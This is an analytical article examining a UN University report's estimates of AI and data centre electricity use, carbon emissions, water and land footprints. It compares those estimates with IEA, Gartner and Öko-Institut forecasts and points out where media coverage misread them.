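The widest disagreement is over who should decide how much AI the world runs. Nair wants his country to build, and the industry bodies want to keep growing with some care. Aczel and colleagues want governments to plan for demand, and companies and users to restrain it. Knott wants elected governments to decide how much AI is needed and to weigh that need against the environmental damage.

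## How much electricity and carbon the 3% figure covers

The "almost 3%" covers data centres of every kind. Aczel and colleagues expect AI alone to use 378 TWh in 2030, a little under 1.2% of the world's electricity. They attribute 93 TWh to AI in 2025, about 0.3% of that year's total. In a newer forecast, reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh in 2030, which would lower the shares slightly, to 2.8% for data centres and 1.1% for AI.

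### How the 3% became AI's

The press release that UNRIC carried opens with 945 TWh for "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence". This could mean all data centres or only those that run AI, and the subheading makes the second, incorrect reading more likely. A list of key numbers further down correctly attributes the 3% to data centres. UN India's *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* repeated the ambiguity by calling data centres "the global infrastructure powering AI" just before the 945 TWh figure.

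The ambiguity led to an error a day after publication. In *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity*, which Live Science later reprinted, Turnbull-McRae (2026) wrote that AI's energy use could double by 2030 to reach 3% of the world's electricity, with emissions equal to the UK's. By the UN University report's figures, AI's electricity use would quadruple between 2025 and 2030 to reach two-fifths of that 3%, and its emissions would be 43% of the UK's.

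The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) avoided this mistake when the IEA first published the 945 TWh projection. It attributed the figure to data centres and quoted the agency's remark that AI was "the most important driver of this growth". That description of AI's role is fair, since AI accounts for more than half of the projected growth even on the UNU-INWEH figures.

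The Star made a different mistake, calling the total about 3% of the world's energy, when electricity is only part of energy use. The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption. At that ratio, 945 TWh (3.4 exajoules) would be about 0.8%.

### Where the numbers come from

The report takes its 945 TWh figure from the IEA and its 93 TWh figure from Gartner, and the two organisations count electricity use differently. The Gartner (2025) release it cites also put the electricity use of all data centres at 448 TWh in 2025, so the report's unsourced 448 TWh figure almost certainly comes from there too.

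Gartner projected that data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030, including 432 TWh for AI-optimised servers, which are built around specialised AI chips. Aczel and colleagues instead multiplied the IEA's total by 40%, a share for which they also cite the IEA.

The report's figure for data centres' electricity use in 2024, 415 TWh, matches the IEA's series, but its 2025 figure, 448 TWh, is Gartner's. Together they imply growth of 8%, whereas Gartner estimated 16% for 2025 and the IEA later estimated 17%, which brought the IEA's own total to 485 TWh. By the IEA's count, the report's 2025 total is about 8% too low, which makes the increase to 2030 look slightly too steep. This does not affect the 3% figure, which comes from the IEA alone.

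The figures for AI have a bigger problem, because the 93 TWh leaves out cooling. Gartner's revised June forecast (2026) divides data centres' 2025 electricity use of 447 TWh into 193 TWh for conventional servers, 95 TWh for AI-optimised servers and 159 TWh for "cooling and other infrastructure". AI servers need cooling and power equipment, so some of the 159 TWh should be counted as AI's. Dividing it in proportion to the servers' own electricity use would raise AI's total from 95 to about 147 TWh, a third of the data centres' total.

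The same adjustment gives about 267 TWh for AI in 2026 and 395 TWh in 2027. On Gartner's June figures, AI could therefore pass in 2027 the 378 TWh that Aczel and colleagues project for 2030. Some of the overhead is certainly due to AI, but a proportional split is only a rough method, because AI servers may sit in newer buildings with more efficient cooling, and "other infrastructure" may include equipment that mostly serves conventional computing.

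The IEA draws the line around whole buildings. In a presentation for the agency, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, showed electricity use tripling between 2025 and 2030 at AI-optimised data centres and growing by 40% at conventional ones. The slides give no exact totals for each group, but the IEA's overall figures of 485 and 950 TWh make it possible to work them out. If *A* is what AI-optimised centres used in 2025 and *C* is what conventional centres used:

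*A + C = 485*

*3A + 1.4C = 950*

By this calculation, AI-optimised centres would use about 170 TWh in 2025 and 510 TWh in 2030. Because the tripling and the 40% are rounded, the 2030 figure could be about 30 TWh higher or lower. AI-optimised centres would account for 35% of data centre electricity in 2025 and 54% in 2030, well above the 20% and 40% in the UNU-INWEH report.

Aczel and colleagues refer to AI workloads, which are not the same as AI servers or AI data centres. Gartner's AI figure excludes conventional servers, where spam filters and recommendation systems often run. The IEA's figure would include any other computing done in a data centre designed for AI. The report's 93 TWh is best read as the electricity used by AI-optimised servers alone, and it is probably too low for AI as a whole.

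To settle AI's share, data centre operators would have to meter servers with AI chips separately and report the cooling and power losses of their buildings. They would also need to report how much of the work on those chips is AI, and how much AI runs on ordinary processors. A sample from the largest operators would narrow the range a great deal, provided they all used the same definition. User numbers can't replace these measurements. The IEA reports that major model providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year, but it has no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI.

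### How forecasters arrive at a total

Nobody can read the world's data centre electricity off a meter. Forecasters usually estimate how many servers are running, from sales of chips and servers and an assumption about how long operators keep them. They then calculate:

*electricity = servers × rated power × hours × utilisation × overhead*

Rated power is the maximum a server is designed to draw. Utilisation is the average power it draws, as a share of that maximum. Overhead is the whole building's electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so a value of 1.3 means that cooling and other losses add 30%.

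Small changes in these assumptions have a large effect on the result. A million AI servers, each with a rated power of 10 kilowatts, would use about 68 TWh a year at a utilisation of 60% and an overhead of 1.3. They would use 53 TWh at 50% and 1.2, and 92 TWh at 70% and 1.5. All of these utilisation and overhead values are reasonable.

Gartner's published figures give an idea of the values behind its forecast. It estimates that the world's data centres had a power demand of 104 gigawatts in 2025 and used 447 TWh of electricity. Drawing 104 gigawatts all year would take 911 TWh, so average use was about half of the stated demand. Gartner's breakdown also implies an overhead of about 1.55, if "other infrastructure" contains no computing equipment.

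A forecast for 2030 needs further assumptions about how many servers companies will buy and whether they can connect them to power. The IEA lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips, and expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Funding is also uncertain. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026, but they increasingly depend on outside investors, who could become less willing to invest.

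Announced projects are a poor guide to how much of this will happen. Developers don't build every project they announce, and when they do build, they often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. Forecasters also have to guess how people will use AI. The IEA's projection assumes rapid growth in energy-intensive uses such as AI agents, because ordinary text answers use too little electricity to account for the expected increase.

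### Whether demand is running ahead of the projection

The IEA's figure of 945 TWh was its central projection for 2030. Its 2025 report also included alternative cases for 2035, ranging from about 700 TWh if AI's growth meets serious obstacles to more than 1,700 TWh if adoption accelerates. In April 2026, the IEA raised its central projection for 2030 slightly, to 950 TWh. It thought shortages had made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but saw room for higher demand after 2030.

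By November the IEA's projection for 2030 was somewhat higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh in its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the direction of governments' existing and announced policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Gartner raised its 2030 forecast much more, from 980 TWh in November 2025 to more than 1,200 TWh seven months later.

The German Öko-Institut's *AI at the expense of climate protection* (2025) projects the highest total, about 1,400 TWh for all data centres in 2030. AI data centres account for about 550 TWh of that, eleven times as much as in 2023. The table shows AI's part as a percentage of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the world to use.

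| Forecast | Data centres, 2025 | Data centres, 2030 | AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öko-Institut, May 2025 | not given | 1,400 TWh | 550 TWh (1.6%) |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 448 TWh | 980 TWh | 432 TWh, servers only (1.3%) |
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | about 510 TWh, calculated above (1.5%) |
| Aczel and colleagues, June 2026 | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | 378 TWh (1.1%) |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 TWh | over 1,200 TWh | not given |

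The UNU-INWEH figure for AI is the lowest in the table. The German Environment Agency's figure of about 300 TWh for 2028, which INSM reported, also suggests higher electricity use. If AI's use grew at a constant rate from 93 TWh in 2025 to 378 TWh in 2030, it would reach only about 216 TWh in 2028. The IEA's figures imply about 330 TWh.

None of the AI figures in the table comes near 3%, but Gartner's June forecast could imply a share considerably larger than 1.2%. With cooling included, AI would account for about 56% of data centre electricity in 2027. If that share stayed the same until 2030, AI would use about 675 TWh, or 2% of the world's electricity. Turnbull-McRae's sentence would still misread Aczel and colleagues, but it would be closer to the truth.

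Data centres' electricity use has to grow by about 16% a year to rise from 448 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030, or by 14% a year if it starts from the IEA's 485 TWh. Gartner expects it to grow by 26% in 2026, to 565 TWh, about 45 TWh more than steady 16% growth from 448 TWh would give, and to reach 702 TWh in 2027. Growth would then have to slow sharply, to about 10% a year, for the 2030 total to be 945 TWh.

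Growth in 2026 is therefore probably above the path, slightly if the IEA is right and substantially if Gartner is. Investment and construction also suggest faster growth. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. However, Gartner's 26% is a mid-year forecast, and a shortage of transformers or memory chips could delay servers that companies have already paid for. Even so, the 945 TWh estimate now looks more cautious than alarmist.

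### The carbon total and a changing electricity mix

The UN University report's fixed factor of 0.42 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour conflicts with the IEA's expectations for 2030. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewables and nuclear energy will supply half of the world's electricity by then. According to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, the agency expects renewables, gas and nuclear to meet all the additional demand and emissions from power stations to fall.

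The report's emissions factor would be too high for 2030 even if power stations emitted as much that year as in 2025. The IEA expects world electricity use to grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, so each kilowatt-hour would carry about 0.35 kg of carbon, 16% less than in 2025. The footprint of 945 TWh would then be about 335 million tonnes instead of 399 million, and AI's part about 134 million tonnes instead of 158 million.

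The IEA's forecast for data centres themselves implies a similar reduction in emissions per kilowatt-hour, of 15%. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* forecasts a doubling of their electricity use by 2030 and a 70% rise in their emissions. Aczel and colleagues project a 111% rise in emissions.

The totals also differ. In its April update, the IEA expected data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. A 70% rise from there would give roughly 300 million tonnes in 2030. Aczel and colleagues' figure for 2030 is 399 million tonnes, which is higher than the IEA's figure for 2035. Some of the gap may arise because Kitson refers to carbon dioxide, while Aczel and colleagues include other greenhouse gases.

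The Öko-Institut's estimate of 355 million tonnes for 2030 is similar to the UNU-INWEH total largely by coincidence. The German researchers assume nearly 50% more electricity use, 1,400 TWh compared with 945 TWh, but a much lower carbon factor. Dividing their emissions by their electricity figure gives 0.25 kg per kilowatt-hour, 40% below the 0.42 kg that Aczel and colleagues use. If the two carbon factors were swapped, the UNU-INWEH total would be about 240 million tonnes and the Öko-Institut's about 590 million.

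The total could still be near 399 million tonnes, because the report's carbon factor is probably too high and its electricity projection may well be too low, and these errors would partly offset each other. If data centres use 1,200 TWh in 2030, as Gartner expects, and each kilowatt-hour produces 0.35 kg of emissions, they will emit about 420 million tonnes.

### The electricity that data centres actually draw on

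The electricity mix that data centres use differs from the world average. Gartner estimates that the United States and China account for more than two-thirds of data centres' electricity demand. Aczel and colleagues put the carbon footprint of electricity at 18% below the world average in the United States and 21% above it in China, so a kilowatt-hour that came half from each country would be within 2% of the average. Using one world factor to calculate carbon for 2025 therefore causes less error than it might seem to.

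By 2030 the averages will represent data centres less accurately, because the IEA expects data centres to rely heavily on particular fuels. According to Kitson, gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables will supply about 70% for data centres in the European Union. However, the German study found that data centres abroad often process Europeans' AI requests, with higher emissions.

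These mixes help to divide up existing emissions, but a government deciding whether to approve a new data centre needs to know how much the centre will change emissions. Analysts distinguish between **average emissions**, a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies, and **marginal emissions**, the extra emissions caused by extra demand. The marginal figure depends on which power station increases its output to meet that demand.

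Suppose a grid gets half of its electricity from hydropower, which emits almost no carbon, and half from gas plants that emit 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the average is 0.2 kg. If the dams are already producing all they can, the gas plants will have to supply a new data centre, and each kilowatt-hour it uses will add 0.4 kg. On a grid that runs mostly on coal, each extra kilowatt-hour can add less than the average if a gas plant supplies it. Over several years, the added emissions also depend on what companies build or keep open because they expect the demand.

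Aczel and colleagues mix average and marginal emissions. They calculate every carbon total with average factors, but in a caption they use a chart of the world's electricity supply to explain the footprint of "the marginal electricity used by AI". A chart of the average mix can't show which power stations respond to AI's demand. The delayed closure of the Clover coal plant is a case of marginal emissions, but the totals don't reflect it.

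The estimated effect of growth depends heavily on the choice of emission factor. The UN University report projects that data centres will use 497 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, which adds about 210 million tonnes of CO2e at the report's average factor. If gas plants supplied all of the extra electricity at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, the increase would be similar, at about 200 million tonnes. If coal plants supplied it at about 0.9 kg, the increase would be nearly 450 million tonnes. If it all came from new wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built, the increase would be close to zero.

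The IEA's forecast that renewables will meet much of the world's new demand doesn't show which case is closest. Developers would build many of those wind and solar farms even if data centres stopped growing, so Madani's objection to claims of renewable power applies to them. But technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable electricity, according to Kauf, and some of their long-term contracts pay for projects that would have struggled to get financing. Researchers would need to model each grid with and without the data centres to separate these effects.

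That work is most urgent in the United States, where data centres contributed around half of the growth in electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Demand on that scale influences which power stations companies build and close, so the country's average emissions of about 0.34 kg per kilowatt-hour are a poor estimate of the emissions from additional demand.

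The link is simplest where a data centre has its own gas plant. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power may serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. At half capacity, these plants would generate about 66 to 118 TWh a year, or 7 to 12% of the electricity the agency expects data centres to use. They would emit at least 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, and operators would be responsible for all of those emissions, however clean the public grid became.

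## Why estimates of AI's water use differ so widely

Aczel and colleagues project a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres for all data centres in 2030, including 3.7 trillion for AI. The IEA expects data centres to consume about 1.2 trillion litres that year. Both use the IEA's projection of 945 TWh of electricity use, so the eightfold gap comes almost entirely from what each counts as water use.

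The 9.3 trillion litres covers only water used to generate electricity, but several news accounts said it was for cooling servers. New Zealand's Science Media Centre introduced its experts' comments by referring to "the water used to cool AI data centers". ScienceAlert's *AI Could Soon Use More Water Than Humanity Drinks, UN Report Warns* (2026), a reprint of Turnbull-McRae's article, also said the water was for cooling.

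The press release that UNRIC carried probably contributed to the mistake, because it describes a water footprint "from cooling and power generation". The phrase can be read correctly, since power stations also need cooling, but most readers will think of cooling servers. Other reporters avoided the error. The Associated Press story, published as WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), noted that the study didn't examine the water that cools data centres. Schonhardt (2026), in *AI's environmental impacts not fully understood, UN says*, described the figure as the water needed to generate data centres' electricity.

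### What goes into ten litres per kilowatt-hour

Three quite different uses of water go into the report's factor of 9.86 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Coal and nuclear plants, and most gas plants, boil water to drive a turbine and then condense the steam. A plant with a cooling tower does this by evaporating water, typically 2 to 3 litres per kilowatt-hour for coal or nuclear power and less than 1 litre for a modern gas plant. Hydropower reservoirs also lose water to evaporation, and some analysts count that loss as part of the electricity's water use. Bioenergy needs most of its water to grow crops, which release it through their leaves. Footprint studies often count rain as well as irrigation, although much of that rain would have evaporated from the land whatever grew there.

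Aczel and colleagues don't say how much each of these contributes. The closest they come is saying that bioenergy's water footprint is on average more than 30 times that of coal. Two of the six earlier works behind their factors are regional studies of power generation, one on the European Union and one on the Middle East and North Africa, and a reader can't tell how they turned them into a world average.

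*The Water Footprint of Data Centers* (Ristic, Madani and Makuch, 2015), the oldest of the six, shows how uncertain such factors can be. Its estimate, which it describes as preliminary, covers cooling and energy together and ranges from 1,047 to 151,061 cubic metres per terajoule, or 3.8 to 544 litres per kilowatt-hour. The high end can't be typical of the world's electricity, but a 144-fold range is a good reason to publish more than a single number, and the 2026 report gives one factor with no range.

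The table below is a rough reconstruction of the factor, showing what probably drives it. It uses approximate shares of the world's electricity, typical evaporation at thermal power stations and a bioenergy value 30 times that of coal. The hydropower value is whatever brings the total to 9.86 litres.

| Source | Share of world electricity | Litres per kWh | Contribution to the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
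| Coal | 33% | 2.5 | 0.8 litres |
| Gas | 22% | 0.8 | 0.2 litres |
| Nuclear | 9% | 2.5 | 0.2 litres |
| Wind and solar | 17% | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Bioenergy | 2% | 75 | 1.5 litres |
| Hydropower | 14% | 51 | 7.1 litres |

On these assumptions, reservoirs account for about 70% of the water footprint, and coal, gas and nuclear plants for only about 12%. The figure of 51 litres per kilowatt-hour for hydropower is inferred, not taken from the UN University report, but it fits the report's figure for Brazil. The report puts the water footprint of Brazilian electricity at 191% above the world average, or about 29 litres per kilowatt-hour. Dams supply a little over half of Brazil's electricity, and at 51 litres they would account for about 28 of the 29. That leaves too little for the country's bioenergy, so 51 may be somewhat high. A 2003 study from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory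 gave higher figures, with 68 litres for hydropower and 1.8 for thermal plants.

### How to count evaporation from reservoirs

Experts disagree about whether hydropower consumes water. Mytton, in *How much water do data centers use?*, writes that it doesn't, because the water can still be used downstream. But Madani, presenting his earlier work on bitcoin, said that even hydropower "has a huge footprint", according to Inside Water's *Bitcoin hurting land, carbon… and water?* Mytton is referring to the water that passes through the turbines and returns to the river, while Madani is referring to the water lost to evaporation from the lake behind the dam.

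Analysts who count the evaporation must still decide how much of it to attribute to electricity. A reservoir of 100 square kilometres that loses 1.5 metres of water a year from its surface loses 150 billion litres. If the dam generates 3 TWh a year and all of the evaporation is attributed to electricity, the water footprint is 50 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Many reservoirs also store water for irrigation, supply towns or hold back floods. If half of the evaporation is attributed to those uses, the footprint of the electricity falls to 25 litres. An estimate can also subtract the water that the land lost through evaporation and plants before the dam flooded it. If that was 0.9 metres a year, the reservoir adds only 0.6 metres, and the footprint is 20 litres. Applying both adjustments gives 10 litres, a fifth of the original figure.

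These choices greatly affect the projection for 2030. In the reconstruction above, attributing only half of the reservoir evaporation to electricity would lower the world factor to about 6.3 litres and the total from 9.3 trillion litres to about 6 trillion. Excluding reservoirs entirely would lower the factor to 2.7 litres and the total to 2.6 trillion. Excluding bioenergy as well would leave only the water for coal, gas and nuclear plants, about 1.2 trillion litres.

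Leaving reservoirs out understates hydropower's water use, since a dam built mainly for electricity does take water from the river. But where farmers and towns depend on the same reservoir, attributing all of the evaporation to electricity overstates it. The 9.3 trillion litres is therefore better read as near the top of a plausible range than as a central estimate.

Reservoir evaporation also depends very little on how much electricity people use. If a new data centre buys power from an existing dam, the lake stays about the same size and loses about the same amount of water. The footprint factor assigns the data centre a share of a loss that was already happening, much as an average carbon factor does with a grid's existing emissions. A data centre adds to evaporation only if demand leads someone to build another reservoir, or if other power stations have to generate more because the dam's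 output is already committed.

Two other simplifications probably push the total up. One is the use of a world average for the water footprint of electricity, even though data centres are concentrated in the United States. The authors put the footprint 43 to 66% below that average for a group of places that includes the United States, which works out at 3.4 to 5.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. If 45% of data centre electricity is American and the rest has the world-average footprint, the 2025 total falls from about 4.4 trillion litres to between 3.1 and 3.6 trillion.

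The calculation also simplifies by keeping the factor fixed until 2030. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water while they run. Oxford e-Research Centre's *the true cost of water guzzling data centres* projects that by 2030 they will cut water withdrawals for power generation by as much as 50% in the UK and 25% in the United States, but only 10% in India. If wind and solar met all the growth in world electricity use that the IEA forecasts, the factor would fall to about 8.3 litres and the 2030 total to about 7.8 trillion litres.

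### Estimates with other boundaries

The IEA's *Energy and AI* estimated that the world's data centres consumed about 560 billion litres of water a year in 2025, and projected that this would reach about 1,200 billion in 2030. Those figures cover more stages than the UNU-INWEH total, since they include on-site cooling and chip manufacturing as well as electricity and fuel supply. Yet they come to only about 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is too little to include reservoir evaporation on anything like the scale that Aczel and colleagues assume.

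The German Öko-Institut counts only the water that cools data centres, and expects it to reach 664 billion litres in 2030. It also projects electricity use of 1,400 TWh, which works out at about 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Older American figures are much higher. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Here's How Much Water All US Data Centers Consume*, researchers estimated that an average data centre used 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour on site, and that generating the electricity took another 7.6 litres. Counting both, they estimated that US data centres consumed 626 billion litres in 2014. This is more than the IEA's estimate for the whole world about a decade later, when data centres used far more electricity.

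Recent peer-reviewed work on AI falls between these extremes. Alex de Vries-Gao, writing in *Patterns* in December 2025, estimated AI's water footprint that year at 313 to 765 billion litres, including both cooling and electricity. Aczel and colleagues estimate that AI's electricity use alone accounted for just over 900 billion litres in 2025.

| Estimate | What it counts | Year | Billion litres |
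|---|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues | Electricity for all data centres | 2030 | 9,300 |
| Aczel and colleagues | Electricity for AI | 2030 | 3,700 |
| IEA | Electricity and fuel supply, on-site cooling and chip manufacture for all data centres | 2030 | 1,200 |
| Öko-Institut | On-site cooling for all data centres | 2030 | 664 |
| Aczel and colleagues | Electricity for AI | 2025 | over 900 |
| de Vries-Gao | Electricity and on-site cooling for AI | 2025 | 313–765 |
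| Data Center Knowledge | Electricity and on-site cooling for US data centres | 2014 | 626 |

The same differences explain why estimates of the water used for a single chatbot answer vary so much, and why a company's low figure and a campaigner's high one can both be right. A ChatGPT prompt that uses 0.42 Wh of electricity has a water footprint of about 4 millilitres by the UNU-INWEH factor. On-site cooling alone would use 0.2 millilitres at the Öko-Institut's rate or 0.8 at the older American one.

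The table also allows a rough estimate of the direct cooling water that the UNU-INWEH total leaves out. At 0.5 to 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, 945 TWh would need roughly 0.45 to 1.7 trillion litres, which would add 5 to 18% to the 9.3 trillion. This omission is modest for a world total, but cooling water matters much more to people living near a data centre, because it often comes from the same mains or aquifer as their own water, while the reservoir that supplies the electricity may be hundreds of kilometres away.

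### The hydrologists' objections

Glismann quoted three German hydrologists who criticised the report's treatment of water. Martina Flörke of Ruhr University Bochum said that it doesn't make clear where the data behind the water footprint come from. The report does list its sources in six numbered references, but Flörke is right in practice, because nobody can derive the figure of 9.86 litres from them. A one-page table of litres per kilowatt-hour by power source would have addressed her criticism.

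Petra Döll of Goethe University Frankfurt and Thorsten Wagener of the University of Potsdam objected that the report doesn't distinguish withdrawal from consumption.

A power station can withdraw far more water than it consumes. Some older stations have no cooling tower and pump river water past their condensers once, then return it warmer. Such a plant can withdraw well over 100 litres per kilowatt-hour, of which only about 1 litre evaporates. A plant with a cooling tower withdraws far less but evaporates more, so which of the two uses more water depends on whether withdrawal or consumption is measured.

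The UNU-INWEH factor seems to measure mostly consumption. If it counted withdrawals, power plants that use river water once would probably push the world average well above 10 litres. The Associated Press also described the 4.5 trillion litres used to produce the electricity in 2025 as "consumed". The report should have made clear which it was measuring, but it switches between "withdrawals", "demand" and "footprint".

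Aczel and colleagues argue that withdrawing large volumes of water can strain rivers and aquifers even when some of it goes back, depending on how much is taken and when. This is true, especially in a drought, when a river may be too low or too warm for a power station to use. It is a good reason to report withdrawal and consumption separately, as Döll and Wagener want.

### The comparisons with household water

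The report's comparison with household needs in Sub-Saharan Africa is easy to check:

*1.3 billion people × 20 litres × 365 days = 9.5 trillion litres a year*

The projected 9.3 trillion litres would therefore last them about 358 days, close enough to the full year that the authors claim.

Another version, which Science Media Centre Spain used, is that the same water would meet the drinking needs of the world's 8.1 billion people for 1.6 years. This works only with a much lower baseline of about 2 litres a day, enough for drinking but not for cooking or washing:

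*8.1 billion people × 2 litres × 365 days = 5.9 trillion litres a year*

The two comparisons are consistent, because 9.3 trillion divided by 5.9 trillion is about 1.6. But a reader who sees them separately could easily think that one describes several times as much water as the other.

Both apply to all data centres, but headlines have attributed them to AI. ScienceAlert's headline is wrong even on the report's figures, because AI's 3.7 trillion litres in 2030 is less than two-thirds of what humanity drinks in a year. *Warum verbraucht KI so viel Wasser?* ("Why does AI use so much water?"; Dachwitz, 2026) has a headline about water for 600 million people, which matches the report's figure for all data centres in 2025. The figure for AI is 125 million.

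Flörke's more basic complaint was that comparing a global total with drinking water needs in Sub-Saharan Africa serves no purpose and won't stop the expansion of data centres in Africa. Helen Rutter, a hydrogeologist at the New Zealand research company Lincoln Agritech, saw some use in such comparisons. She told the Science Media Centre that they give people an idea of how much water is taken but don't show the local impact, which has to be assessed for each project.

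Wagener's alternative, a comparison with local industrial users, is more useful for making decisions. Suppose a data centre evaporates a billion litres of water a year. By the report's measure, this is enough for 137,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa. It would also put 500 millimetres of irrigation on 200 hectares of crops. The second comparison can help a local planner, who may have to choose between a farmer and the data centre if both want the same water.

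The global total also looks much smaller next to other uses of water. People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, about 70% of it for agriculture. The projected 9.3 trillion litres is about 0.2% of total withdrawals, though the percentage would be somewhat higher if both figures measured consumption. On this evidence, data centres will not cause a worldwide water shortage, and the report's comparisons make one sound more likely than it is.

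### Why a global total says little about scarcity

AI's water use can still be a problem where water is already scarce, even though its global share is small. A world total gives the same weight to a litre used in Sweden as to one used in Arizona, although saving water in Sweden does not help an aquifer in Arizona.

Rutter was concerned about places where the authorities have already allocated almost all the available water. A new user there has to take water from an existing one, even if the amount is small by national standards. A much larger data centre might make no noticeable difference to a river with plenty of water to spare.

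Landon Marston told Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that he and his colleagues estimated the energy and water use of individual data centres in the United States and traced the water to the watersheds it came from. They found that data centres draw on 90% of the country's watersheds, and that their water consumption varies greatly with their location and source of electricity. The researchers calculated both a water footprint and a water scarcity footprint, which accounts for how much water each region has and needs.

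Newer methods also account for the time of year, weighting each litre by how scarce water is in a particular county and month. If the weight is 0.5 in a wet county and 20 in a dry one, a million litres counts as half a million in the first and 20 million in the second. A data centre could reduce its impact without using less water, for example by moving some of its computing away from dry places during the summer. The UNU-INWEH method would not show that improvement because it gives every litre the same weight.

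Scarcity accounting needs far more information than a world total does. Analysts have to know where each data centre is, how it is cooled and which power stations supply it, which may be in a different river basin from the servers. Many countries don't have these data. Germany's federal government wants a large expansion of data centres but has given no figures for their water use, and researchers produced a first estimate only in November 2026. Dachwitz's *Bau von Riesen-Rechenzentren könnte Wasserverbrauch mehr als verdoppeln* (2026), which reports on that study for Greenpeace, says that building giant data centres could more than double water consumption and that the researchers criticised the industry's lack of transparency.

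## Whether low-carbon electricity costs more water and land

Aczel and colleagues warn that low-carbon electricity can still use a lot of water and land. For example, replacing coal with bioenergy (burning wood, crops or farm waste) cuts the carbon footprint by 72% on average, but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100. In Brazil, where dams supply most of the electricity, its carbon footprint is 77% below the world average, but its water and land footprints are nearly three times the average.

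Both examples are sound, but they involve bioenergy and hydropower, which use far more water than other low-carbon sources and can use far more land. Most new low-carbon power stations are solar and wind farms, and the warning is only partly true of them.

Land footprints are calculated differently from water footprints because a power station occupies the same land year after year. Researchers divide the area of that land by the electricity it yields in a year. If a coal plant and its mine cover 1,000 hectares and supply 1 TWh a year, each kilowatt-hour has a footprint of 100 square centimetres. Aczel and colleagues attribute 0.9 square kilometres to training GPT-4, which is the land its power supply occupies for one year rather than uses up.

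The 14,500 square kilometres that UNU-INWEH projects for data centres in 2030 is about 0.01% of the world's ice-free land. *Land-use intensity of electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape* (Lovering, Swain and colleagues, 2022) gives the share as 0.4% for the whole energy system and 30 to 38% for agriculture. The land projected for data centres consists of mines, reservoirs and fields scattered over several continents, rather than the single block suggested by UNU-INWEH's comparison with twice the Jakarta metropolitan area.

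### Land and water by power source

Lovering and colleagues gathered data on working power stations in 73 countries. The table gives their median land figures, converted to square centimetres. The carbon figures are medians from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The water figures are typical values, except for hydropower and crops, where they are rough inferences from the UNU-INWEH figures.

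| Source, per kWh | Carbon (g CO2e) | Water (litres) | Land (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 820 | 2–3 | 100 |
| Gas | 490 | under 1 | 41, or 190 with the space between wells |
| Nuclear | 12 | 2–3 | 0.7 |
| Onshore wind | 11 | close to 0 | 13, or 1,200 with the space between turbines |
| Solar farm | 48 | about 0.3 | 200 |
| Hydropower | 24 | about 50, counting all reservoir evaporation | 65 |
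| Bioenergy from crops | 230 | about 75 | 5,800 |
| Bioenergy from waste | varies | mostly cooling water | 13 |

Newer carbon figures are similar. A 2022 assessment by the UN Economic Commission for Europe put coal at 751 grams or more and nuclear power in Europe at 5.6 grams, according to Energy Industry Review's *UNECE*.

Estimates of land use vary more. Ritchie (2022) writes that coal needs 27 times as much land as nuclear power, and solar panels 34 times as much. The medians in the table give ratios of about 140 and 280. One reason for the difference is that Lovering and colleagues leave out the mining of materials for power stations and panels. Solar needs about a quarter more land than coal by Ritchie's ratios, and twice as much by the table's.

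The report's bioenergy example matches the rows for coal and crops. Going from 820 to 230 grams is a 72% cut, and 5,800 square centimetres is 58 times coal's land. The ratio is about 145 with means instead of medians, so a figure of 100 is reasonable. But power stations can also burn waste such as sawdust, straw or sugarcane pulp. Lovering and colleagues count no land for growing this waste, so their land footprint for bioenergy from waste is about an eighth of coal's. The report doesn't distinguish between crops and waste.

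Whether bioenergy comes from crops or waste greatly affects the world total, even though bioenergy supplies only about 2% of electricity. With the table's land figures and the world's electricity mix, excluding the space between turbines or wells, the average is about 185 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour if all bioenergy comes from crops and about 70 if it all comes from waste. Data centres' land footprint in 2030 would then be 17,500 or 6,600 square kilometres, respectively. Aczel and colleagues' factor of 155 is much closer to the crop figure, so well over half of their land footprint may be energy crops and managed forests.

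Hydropower is the other large uncertainty. Among the 952 dams that Lovering and colleagues studied, the median land use is 65 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour but the mean is 1,500, because dams in shallow basins flood much more land than dams in steep valleys. They use the mean to estimate that electricity takes up 72 million hectares worldwide, 80% of it under reservoirs. That averages about 280 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour, nearly double the UNU-INWEH factor.

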